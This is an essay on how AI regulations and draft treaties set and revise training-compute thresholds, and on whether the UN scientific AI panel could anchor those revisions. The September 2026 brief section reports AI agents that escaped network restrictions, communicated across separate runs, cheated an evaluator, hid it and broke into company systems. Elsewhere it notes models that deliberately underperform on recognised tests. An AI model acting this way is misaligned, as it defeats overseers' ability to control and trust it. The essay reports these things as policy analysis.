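|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary" |
| US executive order (2023) | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting security and energy officials | "On a regular basis" |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A state agency, with the approval of a nine-member board | Every year from 2027 |
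| California SB 53 (2025) | The legislature | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |

The executive order never had a real test, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

SB 1047 came closest to giving experts control. Its board would have had to approve any change to the threshold before it took effect. The board would have included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, as well as members from industry and the open-source community. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing among other things that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

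SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and to send recommendations to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider scientific developments, international standards and the views of academics, companies and others. It should also prefer definitions that developers can apply before they start training, which favours thresholds based on compute over those based on test results.

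A yearly deadline at least requires someone to review the threshold. But the legislature can ignore the report, and amending a law can take most of a year. Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. That may be more often than regulators can manage, though a yearly check seems slow given the acceleration Epoch AI found.

They also describe a threshold that would update automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. This would need no vote, but it would let the leading company change the threshold for everyone else. If the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would raise it to 5 × 10²⁶ and exempt many existing models from the rules, even though they would be no safer than before.

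### Is compute the wrong thing to measure?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

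Some specialised models support the objection. Models that predict protein structure, for example, need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose ones, and their abilities depend more on data quality. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover a great many laboratories.

The think tank CERRE (2025) objects on legal grounds. It argues that the EU's law was meant to be technologically neutral, regulating AI by what people use it for, and that a threshold based on a single measure departs from that.

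Defenders mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks that governments use it mainly to decide which models to examine more closely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can test models well themselves. If a rule only requires companies to register large models, a mistake results in some unnecessary paperwork.

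That is a good answer for registration and reporting. It is weaker for the EU's rules, which also require testing and security measures, and weaker still for the prohibitions in some draft treaties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* itself says that restrictions on releasing models would need careful cost-benefit analysis and adaptable criteria.

The replies also address false alarms better than missed models. A harmless model above the threshold creates some work for its developer until tests clear it, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. Regulators can reduce this risk by also covering models with many users or high scores on capability tests, but user counts and test scores are usually available only after training.

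Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its methods. The threshold could then stay fixed, because this adjustment would replace dividing the threshold by *g*ᵗ. But someone would have to estimate the efficiency of each new model, and companies keep the necessary details secret.

Even ordinary compute figures come largely from the companies. In November 2026 several campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Outside checks are possible in principle, since the owner of a data centre can see how many chips a customer ran and for how long, but they are harder when the developer owns the data centre.

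## Could an AI treaty tie its thresholds to expert findings?

An AI treaty could tie its thresholds to expert findings, and several published drafts propose ways to do it. In the most detailed one, the head of an expert body can lower the limits on AI training immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. The other drafts give the decision to governments, experts or both, but don't specify when a change would take effect. No government has adopted any of these drafts.

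The EU and California use thresholds to decide which models need extra safeguards. Most of the treaty drafts go further and ban training above a certain amount of compute, so a mistake in the number has worse consequences. A limit that is too high may let someone build a dangerous model, and one that is too low stops harmless research.

### How the drafts would change their numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty with two thresholds. States would ban models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, because better methods will let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. But the articles on these reviews contain no voting rule and no date on which a new threshold would become binding. Under the usual default in treaty law, a change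 would then bind only the states that accepted it. The treaty would also commit governments to negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would later adjust both thresholds itself.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much longer draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of very capable AI. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP.

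An Executive Council, at first just the US and China, governs this agreement by consensus. A technical body under the council tracks chips, tests models and proposes new thresholds. The body's Director-General can make an urgent change immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. After 30 days the change needs the council's approval, and either member can veto it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft still requires the council to decide unanimously.

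The procedure for less urgent changes is less clear. One article has the technical body propose them, while another lets it make them unless a council member vetoes them. If a member does nothing, the change would be blocked under the first article but go through under the second.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for an expert panel that meets regularly to revise the thresholds, and for regulators who can act quickly. It is the only proposal to suggest how experts might choose a new threshold. The threshold would move when a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the best earlier models had needed.

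Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set and revise the threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to give the institutes access to a model's inner workings during training, and governments would have to pause any project that the institutes judged too dangerous. The proposal has no timetable for revisions and no rule for resolving disagreements between institutes. Disagreements seem likely, since an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country, and the others would have to trust its results. When the proposal came out in 2025, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

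| Draft | Ban above (FLOP) | Oversight above (FLOP) | Who changes the numbers | When a change binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | Governments, and later an agency | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | A technical body, unless the US or China objects | At once if urgent, but only for 30 days without approval |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | An expert panel and regulators | Not specified |
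| Scholefield and colleagues | None | Left to the institutes | AI safety institutes | Not specified |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing agreements of this kind. Only four give a numerical threshold for a ban, at 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP. One of the 10²⁷ figures comes from a later plan by Miotti and others, so Miotti's proposed threshold has risen a thousandfold since the 2023 draft. People with similar fears about AI thus disagree by a factor of a thousand on where a ban should begin. An expert body could track how fast a threshold goes out of date, but the initial threshold would probably be a political bargain.

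### A worked example: a tenfold drop

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its expert panel finds that a dangerous capability once requiring that much compute now requires a tenth of it. The limit would have to fall to 10²³ to keep covering the capability. A drop of this size is plausible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

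Under a four-year cycle copied from the ozone treaty, the panel's assessment comes out at the end of December. Governments lower the limit at their meeting the following November, and the change binds about eight months later, as the ozone adjustments of 1990 and 1995 did. That adds up to 18 months if the finding is ready in time for the assessment. If it just misses one, it waits another four years, and the limit falls after five and a half. (A party could also propose an adjustment between assessments, which would take at least 14 months, including the six months' notice.)

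With a yearly review like Miotti's, up to 12 months can pass between the finding and the next meeting. If the change again takes eight months to become binding, the new limit applies eight to 20 months after the finding. Governments could shorten this to a year at most by agreeing beforehand that changes become binding immediately.

Under the 30-day power, the Director-General can lower the limit on the day of the finding.

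Methods keep improving while governments deliberate. Scher and colleagues put the long-run trend at a threefold fall in the compute needed each year. If that trend continued after the jump, the new limit would already be too high on the day it took effect under both of the slower routes:

| Route | Time until the 10²³ limit binds | Compute the capability needs by then (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year cycle, finding just in time | 18 months | 1.9 × 10²² |
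| Four-year cycle, finding just too late | 5.5 years | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Yearly review, finding just before a meeting | 8 months | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Yearly review, finding just after a meeting | 20 months | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 30-day power | None | 10²³ |

In the slowest case, a single H100 running at full speed could do the training in about three days. A panel that knows its advice will take 18 months to become binding should therefore recommend a limit that suits the date it takes effect, about 2 × 10²² in this example, rather than the day the panel reports.

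These times also depend on governments agreeing at their first attempt. If they don't, only the 30-day power produces a new limit, and that limit expires after 30 days.

### After day 30

A country whose developers want to train models between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP could end the emergency limit by not acting. The draft doesn't settle whether the Director-General could issue the same change again the next day, or whether a council member could use its veto within the 30 days. Another clause gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions generally, which suggests that a member could use it in that period.

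WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency that no government can veto, but the declaration obliges governments to do very little. The Director-General in the AI draft could stop some of the most valuable projects in the world, and governments may accept that power only with a short time limit.

The 30-day limit is less harmful in the example than it seems, because under this draft a run of 10²³ FLOP would still need both inspectors' approval after the emergency change lapsed. If monitoring showed worrying capabilities, the technical body could also pause a whole class of training runs until it judged them safe, with no 30-day limit. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so if the saving came from a new method, the body could leave that method off the list.

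The gap between the two thresholds gives the treaty's parties time to update them. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a capability that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four years to drop below 10²², where monitoring ends. A sudden tenfold drop would shorten that to about two years. Miotti's wider gap, from 10²¹ to 10²⁴, would last a little over six years without such a drop. A wide band of monitored training probably does more for safety than a faster update clause because it leaves time for a slow procedure, but it also requires many more developers to accept inspections.

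### Would the experts know enough?

To make the finding in the example, a panel has to know how much compute the newest models used and what they can do. Companies keep much of this secret.

Scher and colleagues would give the technical body access rights that no ozone or chemicals panel has. The Stockholm committee, for example, had to rely on what the airline industry told it about UV-328. Under their proposal, a government would have to give the body all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total compute, before any training run above 10²² FLOP. The body's staff would examine the material under supervision and couldn't take it away. They could refuse the run if they didn't get enough access. They could also require tests of finished models, and the results would be used in decisions on thresholds.

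But the technical body must also pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. Companies in each country would have good reason to fear that their methods would end up in the other. The rule may be necessary for two governments that don't trust each other, but it gives companies a strong reason to lobby against the treaty.

The access rights cover only the runs that governments declare, so the panel could still miss a method developed in small experiments or at a hidden site. Technology might eventually allow checks that reveal less, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that treaty proposals depend on tools that aren't ready for this use, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. Scher and colleagues would at first station people next to the chips instead.

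The second half of the finding, what a model can do, rests on tests that are still unreliable. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, an update of a policy paper written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, argues that such tests would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and capabilities, which nobody has. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have had to restore them after the second.

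Tests can also exaggerate a danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test for that dangerous ability, but isn't necessarily dangerous if it passes. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to someone trying to make a weapon.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that tests can't catch unknown risks and would use them only to adjust a compute threshold, with a large safety margin. In the example, the tests might show that the capability now needs between a fifth and a twentieth of the old compute, which would put the right limit between 5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Experts can report that range, but choosing a point within it depends on how much risk governments will accept. If governments agree in advance to set the limit at the lower, more cautious end, they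 avoid arguing about it each time with particular companies in mind.

Miotti would require developers to show that a model is safe before training it. Uncertain test results would then be a reason to keep limits low. Supporters of the whaling moratorium made the same argument, and it has the same difficulty here. Developers can't yet explain how their models reach conclusions, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban, whatever the threshold.

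### Which way should the default run?

Scher and colleagues let the US and China keep their vetoes, which avoids the obvious objection to expert-set limits that the two would never give them up. The proposal gives them control of the council because no agreement would work without both countries. Finke adds that governments change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and that they are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little control. That risk is greater if no country can switch off another's chips.

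A treaty could keep the vetoes but change what happens when the council can't agree. An expert finding could tighten a limit automatically, and governments would have to vote to loosen it. In the example, the limit would fall to 10²³ FLOP on the day of the finding and stay there until both countries agreed to raise it.

The MIRI draft lets its technical body exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. An exemption stands unless either of the two council members vetoes it, while an emergency tightening lapses unless both approve it. This makes it easier to loosen the rules than to tighten them, which seems wrong for a treaty meant to err on the side of caution.

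A serious drawback of automatic tightening is that a minority could keep an outdated limit in place, as has happened with the whaling moratorium. One country on a two-member council could refuse to raise a compute limit that turned out to be stricter than necessary. A government whose models are behind might refuse just to hold its rival back. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

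Governments could reduce this risk by limiting how far experts may lower a threshold in one step, as the tuna commission caps changes in its catch limit. They could also make each tightening expire after a year unless the panel confirmed it with new evidence. A year would at least give governments time to meet and examine the finding; 30 days may be too short for that.

An unhappy government could still leave the treaty. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal at four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it, because four months is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. Under such a clause, an expert body could hold a determined government to a lower limit for only a few months. But Finke includes the clause mainly in case a country outside the treaty starts to catch up, and would omit it if every country able to build advanced AI had joined.

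Finke would give experts less power over loosening the limits. The restrictions would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely relaxing them, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Those conditions would then need the parties' agreement. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke keeps the decision with governments because they differ in how dangerous they think AI is, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions too lax or too strict for some of them.

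That is a reasonable division of labour. Tightening a threshold by mistake delays some useful models, but governments can correct it later. Loosening one by mistake could lead to a model that nobody can control, which a later vote wouldn't fix.

### Who would try to capture the panel?

The more a finding can change a treaty's thresholds without a further decision, the more people will try to influence it. In the MIRI draft, the US and China jointly appoint the Director-General for four years, can renew the appointment once and can recall the Director-General at any time. A Director-General hoping for a second term would hesitate to lower a limit that either country wanted to keep. A single, longer term would reduce this pressure.

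Companies would have a lot of money at stake, so Finke expects them to work hard to meet the letter of any condition for relaxing the limits, regardless of its purpose. People who want to keep the limits could cheat as well. If the treaty relaxed them after a period without AI accidents, for example, someone could cause one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' rule also gives developers a reason to hide unusually efficient models or make them perform badly on the tests, because revealing such a model lowers the threshold for everyone, including its developer. Inspectors and whistleblowers could catch some of this, and the MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum.

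Experts who help set the thresholds can have a conflict of interest. Under Miotti's treaty, the future agency would adjust the thresholds and also research powerful AI, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. In Miotti's policy paper, an international consortium would enforce the limit and be the only organisation allowed to exceed it. Its scientists would be judging whether they were ready to do the work they had joined to do. Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption for an international laboratory, which avoids this conflict.

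A panel is harder to capture when it answers narrow questions using criteria agreed in advance. Finke warns against asking experts for the overall chance that AI will cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, because members would have to weigh mass unemployment against the loss of human control, and governments may weigh them differently. Asking whether any model has reached a certain test score with a tenth of the compute previously needed requires much less of this judgment. Some of the lobbying would move to the choice of test, but at least it would happen before anyone knew which company the result would hurt.

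### Limits too low to enforce

A treaty can change a threshold in a day, but the new threshold is useful only if someone can detect violations. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a hidden data centre must be to escape outside detection. Satellites can reliably spot one with about 10,000 H100s, because it needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

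A container of that size would need almost four months at full speed to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 12 days if the limit fell to 10²³. The panel's finding would therefore create many more potential violators and make each one harder to find.

The same problem affects the rule on who must accept monitoring. The MIRI draft covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. To keep pace with a tenfold drop, that figure would have to fall to 1.6, which by MIRI's comparison is about as much computing power as five to 16 ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor household computers, and this is a large part of their case for banning research into more efficient training methods. That ban is probably the most contentious part of their draft.

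An AI treaty would therefore need experts on detection as well as on capabilities, much as the ozone treaty has separate panels for science and technology. The AI experts would have to report how much compute a dangerous model needs and the smallest hidden cluster that inspectors could plausibly find.

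## Could the UN's scientific panel on AI anchor treaty revisions?

The UN's scientific panel on AI could supply evidence for changing a treaty's limits, but it can't yet produce findings precise enough to justify a specific change. It reviews existing research, has no right to AI companies' data and isn't allowed to tell governments what to do. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and a treaty on training compute would achieve little without US participation.

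### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days.

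No government has to respond to the panel's work. Its formal position is therefore weaker than that of the ozone panels, whose assessments the parties must at least take into account.

The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. A compute limit would be hard to confine to non-military AI, because armies and companies can use the same chips and training methods. The panel could still report how much compute a civilian model needs to become dangerously capable, and that figure would apply to a military model too. But it couldn't examine the military model itself, even if a government offered access.

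The Secretary-General picks the members from an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution bars UN employees but not company staff or government officials. Minkara, of the UN's Washington office, says the members' backgrounds include the private sector and government. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so while they serve. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on recusal.

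The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record, but the appointments were contested. More than 2,600 people had applied, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. In February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations record. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

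The panel includes two Americans, the most any country can have. A later US government might also accept a finding from a panel that the current one opposed. But a government that wanted to protect its companies from a stricter limit would have a ready excuse to reject the panel's advice.

### The July 2026 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began. The report covers seven subjects, from economics to child safety. The panel's main warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. Policymakers must either act without enough evidence or wait for clear evidence that may come too late.

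The panel doesn't propose a compute threshold. It does report several measures of AI's abilities that a treaty could in principle refer to, though each would make an awkward trigger:

| Measure | What the panel reports | Difficulty for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that AI agents can complete | Doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with 6.6 months before | Covers only software and research tasks |
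| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests | Up 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before | A higher score doesn't point to any particular danger |
| GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science | Best score up from 36% in 2023 to about 95% | Can hardly separate a very good model from a better one |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 hard questions | Best score up from 8% to 45% in 16 months | A model may have seen published answers in training |

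None of these measures shows how much compute a model needed to reach its score, which the parties to a treaty would have to know before lowering a compute limit. The panel also warns that some models can recognise a test and might do worse on purpose, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

The first measure also shows how quickly a yearly report goes out of date. If the length of tasks agents can manage doubles every 4.6 months, it grows about sixfold in a year. Agents that could manage four-hour tasks in one report would manage tasks of about 24 hours by the next.

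The panel describes the report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't explain how many members must agree for consensus, and it records no dissents. It is more open about what researchers don't know, noting that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten and listing seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. One is how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic, one of the dangers a compute limit would be meant to prevent.

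### The September 2026 brief

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the brief, between May and July 2026 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

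The panel published the brief on 21 September, about two months after the incident. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, earlier research, and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel worried more about how companies now train agents, because the training can give agents unintended aims, and they may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it. It concluded that stopping the agents in this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

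On the most disputed question, the brief reports that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome of losing control of AI, while others think it highly unlikely. The panel found no reliable estimate of the odds. The panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might borrow.

The findings don't include a figure that could be used to raise or lower a compute threshold. They would fit better with a rule based on behaviour, such as a duty to suspend a type of training after a model breaks out of its test environment. The MIRI draft treaty would give its technical body a similar power to pause training. Governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as breaking out, or each case would lead to an argument about whether the model or the company was at fault.

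Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out. His attendance shows some interest among governments, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a policy because of the brief. The panel's next yearly report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

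### How much say should governments have?

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a dispute that the resolution left unsettled. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its members. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so this is partly an insider's account of one side.

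Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves and then apply them. Oweke thinks this is a lot to ask of 40 people who mostly meet online and most of whom don't know UN procedure.

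Governments agreed much more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Like the ozone treaty's industry experts, they may bring useful knowledge, but the panel has no public procedure for keeping them out of decisions that affect their employers.

Independence from governments has helped the AI panel work quickly. It produced a report and a brief in just over seven months, while the UN's new chemicals panel, whose rules governments control, couldn't adopt an agenda at its first session. The drawback may come later, when governments have to act on findings they had no part in shaping. Governments' review of the climate panel's summaries is slow, but it makes the findings harder for them to disown.

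### Critics and defenders

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel hasn't shown that it is independent. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions, and its report contained no declarations of members' interests. They also object that the panel smoothed over disagreements that its mandate requires it to document. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not an opponent of the idea.

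They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's reports. According to the September press release, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", which partly answers the question.

Their objection about evidence is harder to answer. The panel warns that developers mostly test their own models, but its claims about AI's progress rest heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. That may be unavoidable in a general report, but in a treaty it would let companies supply the figures used to set their own limits.

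Critics also dispute who is to blame when AI goes wrong. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the September brief presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about its models. They would rely on corporate liability, which doesn't depend on contested claims about catastrophe. They also dislike wording that implies the agents have motives, although the brief explains that words like "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour. Eryk Salvaggio, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Tech Policy Press), similarly points out that successive official definitions of AI have dropped the developers' role. The OECD's 2019 definition, for example, still referred to "human-defined objectives".

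How the Hugging Face breach is framed matters for a treaty. If it was mainly a failure of training methods, limits on training look like a sensible response, but if it was mainly careless security, liability and security rules might be enough. The panel mentioned both explanations. It also said liability might fall short because some losses could be too large for any one company to pay. Liability works best when there is someone left to sue and enough money to compensate the victims, and supporters of compute limits worry about cases where there is neither.

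Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the panel with confronting the concentration of AI in a few companies, but faults it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. The resolution doesn't let the panel prescribe policy, so this is really a criticism of the resolution.

Defenders of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI say governments need a shared account of the facts before they can agree on anything. In the panel's press release for its July report, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Most countries can't assess the leading models themselves, so a free report by experts from every region is more useful to them than to the United States or China. But the panel reviewed other people's research and had no way to check what companies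 had told the researchers, so Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, went too far in calling the report's findings "independently verified".

### What anchoring would require

Governments would have to add quite a lot before a treaty could rely on the panel:

| Requirement | What the panel has now | What governments could add |
|---|---|---|
| A request from the treaty's parties | An offer to take on tasks from UN member states | A clause naming the panel, and the General Assembly's consent |
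| Agreed criteria | A general mandate | A test, a score and a safety margin, set out in an annex |
| Access to developers' data | Published research and voluntary disclosures | A legal duty on developers to report compute and allow tests |
| Recusal rules | Disclosure of interests | Published declarations and recusals, as some other treaty bodies have |
| A rule for disagreement | "Broad consensus", undefined | A fixed majority, with written dissents |
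| A faster cycle | A yearly report, plus briefs | A short report on the threshold every few months |

The ban on prescribing policy looks like the biggest obstacle, but the parties could get around it by asking the panel a factual question, such as how much compute the most efficient known model needed to reach a given test score. They would then use a formula in the treaty to convert the answer into a new limit, as the southern bluefin tuna commission does with its survey data. The panel would only report a number, but its members, and anyone who wanted to influence them, would know that the number determined the limit.

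Access to data is harder to arrange. A General Assembly resolution can't require a company to hand over its training records, so that duty would have to come from the treaty and from national laws. Access would also worsen the panel's conflicts of interest, because a member who worked for one developer could see its rivals' secrets. Recusing such members from the final decision wouldn't be enough, so the treaty would have to keep them away from the data, perhaps by giving the work to a small subgroup.

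Speed is a smaller problem, since the September brief shows that the panel can respond to an event within about two months, much faster than the ozone treaty's four-year cycle. But Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" that it expected to update. A provisional text is acceptable for a warning, but a binding limit would need a settled one, because companies would have to know which version of a finding applied to a training run already under way.

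The panel's future is also uncertain. The General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference during the session that begins in September 2027, and the current members' terms end in February 2029. The panel depends on voluntary contributions and whatever support the UN can find within its existing budget. A treaty that named the panel would need its own funding for the panel's work, and a fallback in case the Assembly closed the panel or changed its mandate.

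### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is another candidate. Governments commissioned it at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. It concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, a narrower scope than the UN panel's and closer to what a compute treaty would need.

The International AI Safety Report has also been fairly open about disagreement. The 2025 edition reported that experts' views on losing control of AI varied "greatly", according to press coverage reposted by e-mc2.gr as *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This range of views is more useful to governments than a bare statement of broad consensus,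 although they would still have to decide which view to act on.

The report can provide early warning of a danger. At a summit session on the 2026 edition, Bengio identified a key emerging risk in AI agents that work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* (2026). He spoke on 20 February, about three months before the incident at OpenAI began. But no rule depended on his warning, so it didn't oblige any company to act.

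Replacing the UN panel with this report would therefore solve few of the problems in the table. Its writers also review existing evidence and can't demand data from companies, and unlike the panel's members, they aren't appointed by the General Assembly. The two also wouldn't provide independent checks on each other, because Bengio leads both and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition for its point that governments have to act before the evidence is clear.

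### A body created by the treaty

A treaty could instead create its own expert body, as several published drafts do. Governments could then write the criteria, inspection rights and recusal rules into the same text as the limits. They would not have to reinterpret a UN resolution, and the body could cover military AI training if the parties agreed.

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues for overseeing developers directly and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The agency was operating by 1957, four years after the rivalry between Washington and Moscow had seemed to rule out any such arrangement, because both sides had decided they preferred to see what the other was doing. The precedent is a little less encouraging than it sounds, because the agency's early inspections were limited and it began inspecting all the nuclear material in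 most countries only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

A treaty body would also answer to the governments that created it. In the MIRI draft, those governments are the United States and China, and other countries would have to trust limits based on data they couldn't see. Even without formal power, the UN panel could help these countries by publishing its own estimate of how much compute a dangerous ability requires. A government outside the council could then at least tell whether the treaty's limit was far off.

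The panel could also provide scientific assessments while governments built the new body. If that took four years, as it did for the atomic agency, and the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every 4.6 months, that length would grow more than a thousandfold. The parties would have to revise their first limits several times before their own experts were ready, and the UN panel's reports would be a better basis for those votes than each government's own estimates.
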